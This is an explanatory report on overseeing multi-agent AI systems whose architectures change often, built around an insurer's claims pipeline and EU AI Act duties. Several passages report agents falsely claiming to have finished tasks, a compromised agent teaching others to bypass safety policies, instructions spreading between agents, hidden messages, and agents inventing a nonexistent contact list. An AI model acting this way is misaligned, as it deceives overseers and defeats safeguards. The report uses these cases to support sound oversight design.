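# Human oversight of multi-agent AI systems whose architecture changes often

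## What multi-agent oversight involves and why system designs keep changing

Human oversight of a multi-agent AI system means monitoring its agents closely enough that a responsible person can understand what they do and intervene. An agent is a language model running in a software loop. It plans a step, acts through a tool such as a database query or an email account, observes the result and repeats the process. A multi-agent system has two or more agents that can affect each other's actions or the information they have. Companies use agents to write software, research questions, process documents and answer customers.

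System designs change often. An insurer may handle claims with one agent in March, with a coordinating agent and several specialists in June, and by October with a document-reading service from another firm as well. Each step changes the architecture, which is the set of models, agents, tools, services, prompts and permissions in use at a given moment, and the links between them. By October, a supervision plan written in March refers to parts that no longer exist. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The firms that develop such systems and put them on the market are providers, and much of the change starts with them.

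### The agent loop and the forms built from it

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by Australia's industry department, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model produces text. The harness turns that text into actions, feeds the results back as new input, and can hold an action until a person approves it. The scaffold supplies tools, memory and access to other services. The study uses "planning" to describe outputs that would count as planning if a person produced them, without implying anything about understanding.

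*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary software: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". Code written in advance mostly determines what a conventional program will do, whereas an agent chooses its steps at run time, based on the goal, its observations and the tools it can reach. Nobody can therefore tell from the design beforehand what steps it will take, even in the simplest system, a single agent working alone.

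In an orchestration, one program or agent divides a job among several agents and combines their results. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described one in detail in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025). A lead agent reads the user's question, saves a plan to memory and creates sub-agents, each with an objective, an output format and guidance on which tools to use. The sub-agents search in parallel and report back. The lead agent then decides whether to create more, and at the end a separate agent matches claims to sources. In its prompts, Anthropic recommends one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison and more than ten for complex research, so two questions to the same product can run on different architectures.

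On an internal test, this arrangement outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. It also used about fifteen times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as an ordinary chat, while a single agent uses about four times as many. Anthropic also found that switching to a newer model improved performance more than doubling the old model's token budget did. Given these figures, a deployer could reasonably choose different designs for different tasks, and choose again when a new model is released.

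Orchestrations also differ in where the plan is kept. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, distinguishes an agent that delegates within one conversation, a lead agent that supervises a team whose members message each other, and a script that holds the plan. A person can read a script before it runs but can review an agent's turn-by-turn choices only after the agent has made them. Jobs can also run for days. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 a team of Claude agents began a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and worked largely autonomously for eleven days, with people occasionally commenting on priorities.

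A system can also be a chain of composable services: self-contained functions, often run by other organisations, that the system can call, replace or recombine. The idea predates language models. In the classic version that Foster describes, a client sends a request, a service returns a response, and control goes back to the client. Now the service may contain an agent. Reid and colleagues describe suppliers that sell agents as a service, and customer-facing systems in which a router agent passes each query to a specialist. Passing on a task, data or authority in this way is called a handoff. When a handoff crosses into another company, the two companies' logs are not linked by default. These forms can be freely combined, so a service in the chain may itself be an orchestration that the buyer never sees.

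Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 and found that, outside coding, organisations seldom connected agents to each other on purpose. Staged systems often had only one agent active at a time. The sample was small and selected, and a company can also end up with a multi-agent system without setting out to build one. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes a multi-agent feature that is on by default for Team and Enterprise customers, though an administrator can disable it. Customers may also send their own agents to a service built for people, in which case the system includes an agent that the deployer does not govern.

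### What changes, and how fast

People decide on many of the changes, but often they do not work for the deployer. For example, Anthropic promises on its *Model deprecations* page to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic retired eight Claude models between January and November 2026. It retired Claude Opus 4.1, whose identifier carries the date 5 August 2025, on 5 August 2026, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days after the announcement. A deployer that needs three months to approve a new model could not approve a replacement in that time. Anthropic also removes smaller features. The October 2026 version of its programming interface rejects any request that contains "temperature", a setting that developers used to control how varied a model's output was. These dates are Anthropic's, and some cloud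 platforms that resell its models keep their own schedules.

The software around a model can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in spring 2026 to three such changes. On 4 March, engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March, they shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from idle sessions, but a bug cleared it at every later turn, which made the product forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, they added an instruction limiting the length of replies. Several weeks of testing had found no problem with this instruction, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Although Anthropic wrote the software, its staff at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and neither internal use nor internal tests reproduced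 the faults. A deployer that recorded only the model's name would have had no record of these changes to investigate.

Outside tools change faster still, at least in public collections. Many agents reach their tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to external software. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested remotely hosted servers every week for three months and found that the share still working fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. It also examined the version histories of 515 servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools by the latest version and removed another 22.1%. To measure the effect on agents, the researchers had a language model make similar changes to tools, then tested agents with them. Task fulfilment fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. New and modified tools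 caused the decline, while removing redundant ones made almost no difference. A service under a paid contract ought to be more stable than a free public server, and newer models may cope better, so the figures are best read as a warning about unmanaged dependencies.

Other changes happen while the system is running, such as the creation of sub-agents. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes Claude Code writing its own multi-agent harness for the job at hand, so no diagram of the system exists until the job is under way. The first time such a workflow triggers, the user sees what is about to run and confirms it. The model can also change partway through a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*, when a safety filter detects possible misuse in a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model answers that request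 and the rest of the conversation. The user gets a notice, but whether anyone responsible for oversight also learns of the switch depends on the deployer.

Systems can also alter their tools. Anthropic's research team had an agent try out a faulty tool and rewrite its description, after which other agents finished their tasks in 40% less time. *Position* (2026) proposes that deployed systems routinely add or patch their own tools, committing an edit only if it passes verification. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent may follow a link from another party's agent into areas no one has reviewed, and that sub-agents may keep running after the agent that created them has stopped.

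People wrote the rules behind most of these events. For example, an engineer decided that the filter may switch models, but nobody decided that it should switch in the middle of a particular job. A deployer can review its own planned changes before they take effect and negotiate for notice of a provider's changes, but it can oversee run-time changes only by setting limits in advance and recording each change as it happens.

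A system's behaviour can also drift, meaning that it changes over time without anyone deciding that it should. This can happen even when nobody edits a model, a prompt or a permission. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 model referred to a nonexistent contact list of 93 people. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a matching name, and from then on the agents treated the file as proof that the list was real. Four of them spent four days searching for the list while people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

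Even an accurate date does not identify which architecture handled a job, because old and new versions can run at the same time. Anthropic's research team runs them side by side and moves traffic gradually, since agents may be halfway through a job when an update arrives. The team also reports that small changes to the lead agent can alter the sub-agents' behaviour unpredictably. A configuration snapshot, a dated and versioned copy of the architecture in use, therefore has to be tied to a particular job. It is hard to say how often such changes do harm in ordinary business use. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 355 papers in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* and found that controlled evaluations were common but evidence from sustained operation was scarce.

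### Oversight, observability and accountability

Oversight is a human activity, which Reid and colleagues define as maintaining visibility over agent activity so that "operationally responsible humans can interpret it and intervene". Observability is how well people can establish from outside records what a system did and under what conditions. Accountability is a relation in which an identified party must explain its conduct to someone who can question it and impose consequences.

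A system can be almost perfectly observable without anyone being accountable for its decisions. Suppose an insurer's system refuses a claim for water damage. The trace, the linked record of the steps taken on that claim, is complete and includes the model version, the policy clause, the message from the service that assessed the photographs, and the refusal at 14:07. Every step ran under one account that three departments share. The claims department points out that IT configured the agent, and IT replies that the claims department wrote the refusal rule. The photograph vendor supplied a probability but did not make the decision. A court may still hold the company liable, but no one inside it is responsible for explaining the refusal or correcting the rule.

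Reid and colleagues call this principal attribution failure, where investigators have identified the agent at fault but cannot trace it to an accountable principal, the person or organisation on whose authority it acted. Causes include shared accounts and agents that serve several principals without any record of which one each task was for. The researchers think that mature identity standards can already close these gaps. The insurer lacked accountability evidence, which is records that connect an action to its authority, the applicable rule, its effect and the party that answers for it.

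Conversely, a manager may be formally answerable for the claims agent but have no records to explain what it did. A reviewer who has a perfect trace and a named owner to call, but no power to stop a payment, can provide little oversight.

### Three early proposals for making agents visible

Much of the discussion starts from *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, January 2024), which assesses three measures for finding out who uses agents, where, why and how.

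Agent identifiers are marks on an agent's outputs, such as a header in a request to a bank's interface, that show the other party that an agent is acting and perhaps which one. An identifier can carry an "agent card" listing the agent's test results, permissions and goals, the people involved, and whether a user or another agent launched it. Real-time monitoring automatically checks activity as it occurs and flags or blocks problems such as a breach of permissions or a burst of new sub-agents. It does not require storing the activity, which matters to customers with confidential data, but it catches only problems that can be recognised immediately. Activity logs keep selected inputs and outputs for later investigation. Some harms surface late, so the logs may have to be kept long after the agent stops running.

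Chan and colleagues acknowledged that if agents act for people across many activities, information about the agents is nearly information about the people, and governments or companies could abuse it. They also warned, when sub-agents were still mostly a prospect, that no method existed for determining when an agent had created one.

That paper assumes that the "deployer", the company that operates the agent and serves it to users, sees everything going in and out. This assumption is the weak point for today's deployers. An insurer that buys services from four firms sees only its own end of each exchange. The paper does foresee users combining systems from different companies into one agent, with no single part significant enough for its operator to bother with the measures. A deployer that relies on a chain of bought-in services can end up in the same position.

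Later work shifted its focus from visibility to accountability. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) drew on the law and economics of acting through others to argue that conventional monitoring and enforcement may not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. It included liability alongside visibility as a principle of governance. Reid and colleagues want identifiers that distinguish each running copy of an agent and tie it to a named owner. They also point out that some failures have no decisive step, because many individually reasonable actions combined to cause the harm. Better logs cannot reveal a culprit in those cases. They suggest assigning accountability to roles in advance, so that an organisation can hold someone accountable without first working out exactly what caused the failure.

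Suppose the claimant with the water damage complains in December 2026 about a refusal from May, when the insurer's agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's own interface. That model retired on 15 June, so the insurer cannot rerun the claim on it. The sub-agents ended when the job did, the photograph vendor has updated its service, and the architecture diagram shows a different system. What the insurer can explain about the claim depends on what it kept in May. Which facts must remain available when the architecture diagram is out of date?

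## Defining oversight by the work instead of the system design

The main reason to organise oversight around the work is that facts about the work are still useful after the architecture diagram is out of date. For example, a claimant who asks why an insurer refused to pay for water damage wants to know about the decision, and the policy, the evidence of damage and the cost of repair are the same whether one agent handled the claim or five did.

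An organisation can attach its oversight to work items, which are single jobs with a purpose, a start and an outcome, such as deciding one claim. It could instead attach oversight to the model, to each agent or to the interactions between agents. Someone then approves, monitors and answers for whichever unit it chooses, so the choice affects which failures people notice and how much they have to redo when part of the system changes.

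### Four units of oversight compared

An organisation that oversees models tests each one before use and approves it for certain purposes. This catches faults that a model carries into every system that uses it, such as a tendency to invent facts. It is simple to administer, since a new model needs only a new round of tests. But the tests reveal little about what happens once software gives the model tools. Koch and Wellbrock's *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a review of 24 papers and standards on agents, includes evidence that a model may refuse a harmful request in text but still carry it out through a tool. Model tests would also have missed the Claude Code faults of spring 2026, which came from the software around the model. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), nobody can assess miscoordination, conflict or collusion between agents by evaluating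 a model in isolation.

Overseeing each agent separately shows which tools and permissions it has. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that summarises email, which needs permission to read the inbox but not to send or delete messages. But the number of agents is a design choice. The paper notes that an orchestrator with three specialist sub-agents could count as one AI system or four under EU law, depending on whether anyone markets the sub-agents separately. A deployer that keeps a file on each agent has to start new files whenever an engineer splits or merges agents, and a sub-agent that exists for ten minutes may never get one.

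This approach can also leave out some of the people affected. ISO/IEC 42005, the international standard for assessing an AI system's impact, has a process for identifying them, but Nannini and colleagues found no method in it for tracing effects through sub-agents. An assessment of the orchestrator may therefore omit people affected only by a sub-agent.

In *Coordination transparency* (*AI & Society*), Jeremiah Bohr proposes overseeing the interactions between agents directly, through interaction logs, live monitoring of coordination, hooks that allow intervention, and boundary conditions. Such oversight can catch failures in handoffs, as when one agent passes on a guess and the next treats it as a fact. It cannot establish by itself whether the result was right, because agents can exchange messages flawlessly and still refuse a valid claim. It also depends heavily on the system's design.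 A single agent has no interactions with other agents to oversee, while an orchestrator with four specialists has at least four links, and ten if all five agents can message each other.

Some researchers would instead control the execution path, the sequence of steps that a system takes. Koch and Wellbrock describe policies that depend on the agent's identity, the steps so far, the proposed next action and the state of the organisation. Under such a policy, a payment can be acceptable only after a fraud check. How long a rule like this lasts depends on its wording. If an engineer merges the fraud and payment agents, "the fraud agent must run before the payment agent" stops making sense, but "no payment without a completed fraud check" still applies because it refers to the work.

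Overseeing the work means checking what the system did to the claim and the claimant, whichever part did it. This catches wrong decisions before anyone has traced their cause, and the requirements still apply when engineers replace a part. However, any evidence that the system meets them, such as accuracy figures, is then out of date because it was collected before the change. The approach can also miss faults that have not yet affected a result, such as an agent with access to far more customer files than it needs.

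### The case for the work

Nannini and colleagues sort business agents into nine categories, such as recruitment, accounting and customer service. They conclude that the legal rules that apply to an agent depend on its domain, its external actions and the people whose rights those actions affect, rather than on its internal architecture. An agent that screens job applications and one that summarises meetings may have the same design, but the EU's AI Act treats only the job screening as high-risk.

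They therefore think the provider should first list the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it can affect. To compile the list, someone checks whether each of the agent's tools processes personal data, connects to a smart device or related service, publishes or moderates content on a platform, or operates in a regulated sector. An insurer's payment tool, for example, handles personal data in a regulated sector. If the insurer also receives readings from a customer's leak detector, the question about smart devices applies too. The provider uses the answers to identify which laws to consult.

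This is legal analysis and does not show that organisations which supervise by work item have fewer failures. It addresses providers, but deployers can use the same inventory. They may find it easier to complete because they know what their agents are for, while the provider of a general product has to guess.

There is also a practical argument for defining oversight by the work. Nannini and colleagues point out that *k* tools used over *n* steps allow up to *k*ⁿ paths, far too many to test in any realistic system. Ten tools and six steps allow up to a million. Yet the same claims agent might affect the outside world in only five ways, which a manager can review: it can pay, refuse, ask for documents, write to the claimant or pass the claim to a person.

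The paper also arranges work in four levels. A domain contains business processes, a process contains types of decision, and each type covers individual actions. For an insurer, these could be home insurance, claims handling, the decision to pay, and one payment of $3,200. An action inherits its rules, risk profile and responsible people from the levels above, unless someone sets an exception. Nannini and colleagues consider a rule such as "all financial actions require approval" too coarse, because it delays routine small payments while giving unusual large ones no extra scrutiny. The hierarchy lets an organisation set a general rule for payments and add closer oversight for the few that need it.

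Some architectures suit this approach better than others. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of dividing medical decisions among agents. Designers can give each agent a field of knowledge, as on a panel of hospital specialists, and combine the agents' opinions. Or they can give each agent a task in a standard workflow, which makes faults easier to trace and rules easier to enforce because the decision follows a predictable path. If an insurer uses separate agents for claims intake, assessment, fraud and payment, each agent corresponds to a stage of the work. If the insurer switched to a panel of debating specialists, the definition of the work would still apply, but staff would find it harder to tell where a decision went wrong.

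### Writing the work down

A deployer can describe each kind of work in eight entries. For example, an insurer might decide 400 home claims a week and let its system pay up to $5,000 on a claim without approval.

| Entry | What the insurer writes for home claims |
|---|---|
| Work item | Deciding one home claim, from the claimant's first notice until payment, refusal or withdrawal |
| Purpose | To pay what the policy covers, and to give reasons for any refusal |
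| Permitted effects | Request documents; pay up to $5,000 per claim; send a decision with reasons; pass the claim to a person |
| Forbidden effects | Pay more than $5,000 on a claim without approval; pay an unverified account; change a policy; send claim files to an unapproved company |
| Affected people | The claimant, others living in the home, neighbours with related damage, repairers awaiting payment |
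| Reversibility | Payments are hard to recover. The insurer can reopen a refusal, but the home may deteriorate in the meantime |
| Success test | An experienced claims handler, working from the original documents, reaches the same decision, and the bank's records match it |
| Owner | The head of home claims, who can stop payments and change the rules |

Where the boundary of the work item is drawn affects which payments need approval. Suppose a pipe bursts, the damage is assessed at $3,000 for flooring and $3,000 for furniture, and the system pays the two amounts separately. A $5,000 limit on single payments would allow both, whereas a $5,000 limit on the claim's running total would stop the second payment until someone approved it, because it would bring the total to $6,000.

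Instructions alone do not reliably prevent forbidden effects. Nannini and colleagues point out that a model may not follow an instruction not to delete files. The dependable control is a tool interface that cannot delete them. The insurer's payment system should therefore reject any payment that takes an unapproved claim past $5,000, whatever the agent's prompt contains.

Some requirements cannot become automatic blocks. To identify those that can, Koch and Wellbrock suggest checking whether the event is observable by the time it happens, whether the rule is clear enough to automate, whether intervention can come early enough without defeating the task, and whether evidence could later establish what happened. The insurer can enforce the payment limit while the system runs because the limit is observable, clear and checkable before the money moves. A person has to assess whether the reasons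 for a refusal are adequate, since this is often a matter of judgement. If an approved supplier misuses a claim file on its own premises, the insurer cannot block the misuse and has to rely on audit evidence. If no such evidence would exist, the insurer can only choose its supplier carefully and set the terms of the contract. Koch and Wellbrock add that forcing an unclear rule into an automatic check can make the system worse at its job without making it much more trustworthy.

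The reversibility entry helps determine when someone has to check. For actions that nobody can undo, such as emails to outsiders or financial transactions, Nannini and colleagues consider later review insufficient if it would leave an unacceptable risk. Mistakenly paying $200 for a broken window may be an acceptable risk even if the insurer never recovers the money. A refusal that leaves a family with an unsafe ceiling is more serious, although the insurer can formally reverse it.

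The success test should not rely on the system's own reports. Nannini and colleagues cite experiments by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported completing tasks when the state of the computer system showed otherwise. The insurer therefore compares decisions with the bank's records. Counting completed claims would also be a poor test, because a system that refused every claim would still complete all 400.

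The owner must have power over the outcome. If the insurer made its IT department, which runs the agents but does not set claims policy, the owner, it would risk repeating the dispute that left no one responsible for explaining the water-damage refusal.

### Two redesigns of the claims system

The insurer starts with one agent. It then moves to an orchestrator with separate agents for intake, assessment, fraud and payment. Later it drops its own fraud agent and buys the fraud check from another company.

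| Requirement | One agent | Orchestrator with four agents | Fraud check from another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | $5,000 per claim without approval | Same | Same |
| Owner | Head of home claims | Same | Same |
| Explanation to the claimant | The policy clause and the facts behind the decision | Same | Same |
| Success test | A claims handler decides a sample again; bank records match | Same | Same |
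| Permissions | One account reads files and makes payments | Only the payment agent can pay | The supplier also receives the data its check needs, and no more |
| Handoffs to monitor | None between agents | Between the orchestrator and each specialist | The fraud handoff now leaves the company |
| Explaining a fraud flag | The insurer's own records | The fraud agent's records, which the insurer holds | Reasons that the supplier must provide under its contract |
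| Learning of changes | The insurer's change log and the model provider's notices | Same, with entries for each agent | Also the supplier's notices |
| Stopping the work | Stop the agent | Stop the orchestrator and any specialist still running | Also cut off the supplier and have staff check for fraud |

Buying the fraud check from another organisation changes oversight more than splitting one agent into five, even though the split changes far more of the architecture diagram. Reid and colleagues classify multi-agent systems by how much common governance they can assume between the agents. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, as in an internal claims pipeline. Under federated governance, several organisations run agents in a shared environment with agreed rules, and none of them controls the whole. In open environments, agents meet over public infrastructure with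 no central authority. Even if claimants notice no difference, the purchase takes the insurer out of singular governance, and the insurer can no longer open the fraud agent's records or correct its instructions.

The insurer also cannot assume that the supplier will volunteer much information. Xian and colleagues describe providers that bundle their services partly to share as little as possible. The insurer should therefore get the supplier to agree, before signing the contract, to give reasons for fraud flags and notice of changes.

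The entries marked "same" are requirements, and a redesign can cause the system to violate any of them. For example, an engineer might connect the new payment agent to an older payment tool that does not total payments by claim. The written spending limit would still be $5,000, but the system might no longer enforce it, so the head of home claims has to have the limit tested again.

### Risks that exist only in the architecture

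Some dangers do not appear in any description of the work. Bohr argues that governance designed for human decision-making fails when important outcomes emerge from coordination among machines. Bohr calls applying it to such systems a category error and says it creates "governance illusions", in which people appear to have control through an interface but cannot intervene effectively in how the agents coordinate. A head of claims who looks at a dashboard of 400 finished decisions could be under this illusion. Bohr wants overseers to observe and steer coordination as it happens instead of explaining individual outputs afterwards.

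Agents that are safe alone can cause harm together because each one's output becomes another's input, and tests of single agents may not include those inputs. For example, the intake agent might mark vague answers as "unclear", and the fraud agent might treat several unclear answers as a weak sign of fraud. Both rules are reasonable. But the orchestrator stores past fraud flags and has the intake agent question similar claimants more closely. Those claimants then give more answers, some of them vague, and so collect more marks, flags and questions. People who write in a second language end up being refused, although no agent's instructions call for this and every agent would pass its own test. Behaviour that appears only when agents are combined is called emergent.

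Attackers can exploit such combinations. Nannini and colleagues cite work by Schroeder de Witt on threats that arise only when agents interact, including malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent, messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and attacks whose individual steps all look harmless. They report that in Shapira and colleagues' experiments, a compromised agent used ordinary messages to teach others to bypass safety policies.

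It is less clear how common these failures are in business use. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) develops scenarios in smart electricity grids and social welfare, and a diagram language for showing how agents are connected and how a process unfolds among them. An insurer could use such diagrams to find the fraud loop before launch. Such scenarios show how a failure could happen but not how often it does.

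Shared errors between models are easier to measure. An insurer might buy a fraud check partly because it runs on another company's model and so seems to offer an independent opinion. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using the multiple-choice answers of 71 models from the public leaderboard Helm. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

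Models from the same company tended to share more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Different product names are therefore weak evidence that two models make errors independently.

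Those models are now old, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select that answer.

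These percentages measure how often two models' answers match when both are wrong, not how often both models fail on the same question. This limits what an insurer can learn by comparing the answers. At the Helm rate, a rule that sends every disagreement to a person would miss 60% of the cases in which both models were wrong. If the models chose only between paying and refusing, the rule would miss all of those cases, because there is only one wrong answer.

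Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked mistakes they shared as correct. They recommend calibrating each pairing of judge and model against known answers. This is a good reason for the insurer's success test to use a person working from the original documents instead of another model reading the system's summary.

### Keeping the architecture as dated evidence

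A deployer that defines oversight by the work can still keep a dated snapshot of the system's configuration with each claim as evidence. Suppose claims handlers recheck a sample and find too many refused claims from people who write in a second language. Investigators can compare refusals before and after each redesign to find out when the problem began, then look at what changed. Nannini and colleagues, who put the inventory of actions first, also want versioned snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and policies. They argue that without these snapshots, nobody can distinguish a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation.

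This answers part of Bohr's objection. Anyone who monitors coordination needs to know what the system is supposed to achieve in order to tell which patterns are harmful. The fraud loop is a problem because it leads to wrong refusals. A similar loop that prompted the intake agent to ask for clearer photographs might be an improvement.

But evidence gathered afterwards can come too late. If the loop affects 1% of claims, it affects four a week. A handler who rechecks 20 random claims a week would see an affected claim about once every five weeks, and would need to see several before suspecting a pattern. Where the effects are hard to reverse, the insurer also needs the live monitoring and ways to intervene that Bohr proposes, at least on the handoffs that lead to a payment or refusal.

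Checking claims one at a time can also miss a loss that is large only in total. A fault that added $300 to each of 400 weekly payments would cost $120,000 a week but might not push any claim over the limit. The owner can catch this by reviewing totals and averages as well as individual decisions.

Other patterns would not show up even in one company's totals. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 employers, each interviewing the quarter of applicants that a randomly chosen model ranked highest. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants still received no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if each employer had ranked applicants independently and at random. Some of the gap may reflect real differences between applicants, but no employer could have found this pattern in its own records. Homeowners could face a similar problem if many insurers bought the same fraud check. Detecting it would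 require data from several insurers, which a regulator or an industry body is better placed to collect.

Security is the clearest reason to oversee parts of the architecture directly. A compromised agent could copy claim files for months while the system decided every claim correctly. The success test would not detect this, so the insurer has to check permissions and connections even when the outcomes look good.

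### Work that nobody can list in advance

An insurer can fill in the eight entries for home claims because it knows that is the work the system does. Suppose it also gives employees a general-purpose assistant that can read email, browse the web, run code and connect to new tools. Someone uses the assistant to summarise a meeting one day and to compare two job applicants the next. The applicants have far more at stake than the people at the meeting, but nobody has defined a purpose or success test, or named an owner, for either task.

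Nannini and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for companies that sell general-purpose agent platforms. The company can restrict what customers do, through both contracts and technical limits, or it can design for the strictest rules that foreseeable uses would trigger. They think a general statement that the product is not for high-risk use is not enough if its tools make such use easy. For the insurer, restricting use would remove much of the reason for having a general assistant, while strict controls on everything would make the meeting summaries more cumbersome to produce.

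The insurer cannot predict every request, but as a partial solution it can list what the connected tools can do, such as send, pay, delete and publish. The tool-by-tool questions from the inventory help here because the insurer can answer them without knowing the job. It could then require employees to open a work item, with a purpose and an owner, before the assistant takes any step that is hard to reverse or affects someone else.

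Limits on combinations of permissions also help. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's data protection authority has adopted a rule of thumb that an agent operating without human oversight should not do all three of the following at once: process untrusted input, have access to sensitive data, and take autonomous action affecting individuals. An administrator can apply this rule before anyone knows what the assistant will do.

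A list of effects doesn't show the purpose of an action. Sending a lunch invitation and sending a rejection letter to a job applicant are the same technical action, "send an email". A filter for rejection letters would sometimes be wrong, and an employee in a hurry might not open a work item. New tools make the problem worse. Nannini and colleagues warn that if an agent can find and connect to tools while it runs, the provider's assessment may describe a tool catalogue that is already out of date.

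The insurer can at least prevent its assistant from adding tools without approval. It should also keep the claims payment tool disconnected. Otherwise, an employee who asks the assistant to "sort out" a customer's complaint could trigger a payment outside the claims process, with no fraud check.

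## What the law and standards require deployers to observe

A deployer that has listed its work can look up the legal duties for each kind. This approach suits the EU's AI Act, which bases most duties on a system's purpose. The Act defines an AI system as one that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" that can influence its surroundings. The definition does not mention agents, so it applies regardless of how many a system has. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* treats agents as covered by the existing rules for AI systems and general-purpose models, not as a separate legal category.

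### From the list of work to the duties

The most demanding duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk under Annex I, which covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, or under Annex III, which lists sensitive purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring. Annex III is the relevant one for most office work. Suppose the insurer operates in the EU and uses agents for four kinds of work.

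| Work | Position under the AI Act | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding home claims | Not high-risk. On insurance, Annex III names only risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover | General duties, plus data protection law |
| Ranking job applicants | High-risk | A deployer's high-risk duties |
| Pricing health insurance for individuals | High-risk | The same, plus a fundamental rights impact assessment |
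| Summarising internal meetings | Not high-risk | General duties, plus data protection law |

The first row may look wrong, given how much harm wrongly refusing a claim can do. Nannini and colleagues list customer-service agents as high-risk once they become part of credit or insurance decisions, but Annex III's wording on insurance is narrower. An insurer that kept records only where the AI Act's logging rules apply could therefore keep none for its 400 home claims a week.

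Other law partly fills this gap. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are made without human involvement. Where it permits them, the person can generally demand human intervention, contest the decision and obtain meaningful information about the logic behind it. An insurer that refuses claims automatically must be able to explain a refusal even though the system is not high-risk.

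Some AI Act duties also apply already, whatever the system's risk level. Article 4, as amended in July 2026, requires providers and deployers to take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who operate or use the system, but not to guarantee a particular level. Article 50, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Commission's guidelines on Article 50, published on 20 July, are non-binding but intended to shape national enforcement, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*. Another law firm, Mishcon de Reya, reports that the guidelines contain wording aimed specifically at agents.

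The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) extend high-risk status to agents that coordinate through linked actions, if together they serve a high-risk purpose. Under the draft, an engineer therefore cannot avoid that status by dividing the work among agents. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. An agent that puts CVs into a common format might qualify for this exemption if it worked alone, but not as part of a chain that ranks applicants. Having a person approve the ranking would not change the classification. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that human involvement has no effect on classification under the draft, because the Act requires human oversight of systems that are already high-risk.

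The insurer also has to establish whether it is a provider as well as a deployer. A company is a provider if it develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name, even if only for its own use. An insurer that buys a finished applicant-ranking product is a deployer, but one that assembles a ranking system from a rented model and several purchased services is probably also a provider, with both sets of duties. Substantially modifying a purchased high-risk system can also make the insurer a provider.

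### Logs, overseers and reports

Article 12 requires providers to build high-risk systems, such as the applicant-ranking system, so that they can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify situations in which the system presents a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, and they must support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, the Act specifies the minimum contents of the logs, including the period of each use and the people who verified the result. It gives no such list for ranking applicants, so two providers could reasonably differ over whether to record each message between agents or only the final scores.

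Providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26) must each keep the automatically generated logs under their control. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and be at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for decisions that people may dispute late. If the insurer had applied that minimum to home claims, it could have deleted the records of the May refusal by the end of November, before the claimant complained in December. A deployer should therefore base the period on how long people have to complain or sue, then check it against data protection law, which does not allow a company to keep personal data longer than it needs.

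The words "under its control" matter most when the system includes outside services. Suppose another company marks the applicants' written tests on its own servers. The insurer has to keep what it sent and received. It has no duty to keep the supplier's internal logs, and a supplier that provides only a component may have no logging duty under the Act. The insurer would have to obtain those logs by contract.

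A deployer learns what to watch for mainly from the provider's instructions for use. Article 13 requires these to cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures, along with any changes the provider planned and assessed in advance. Where relevant, they must also explain how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs.

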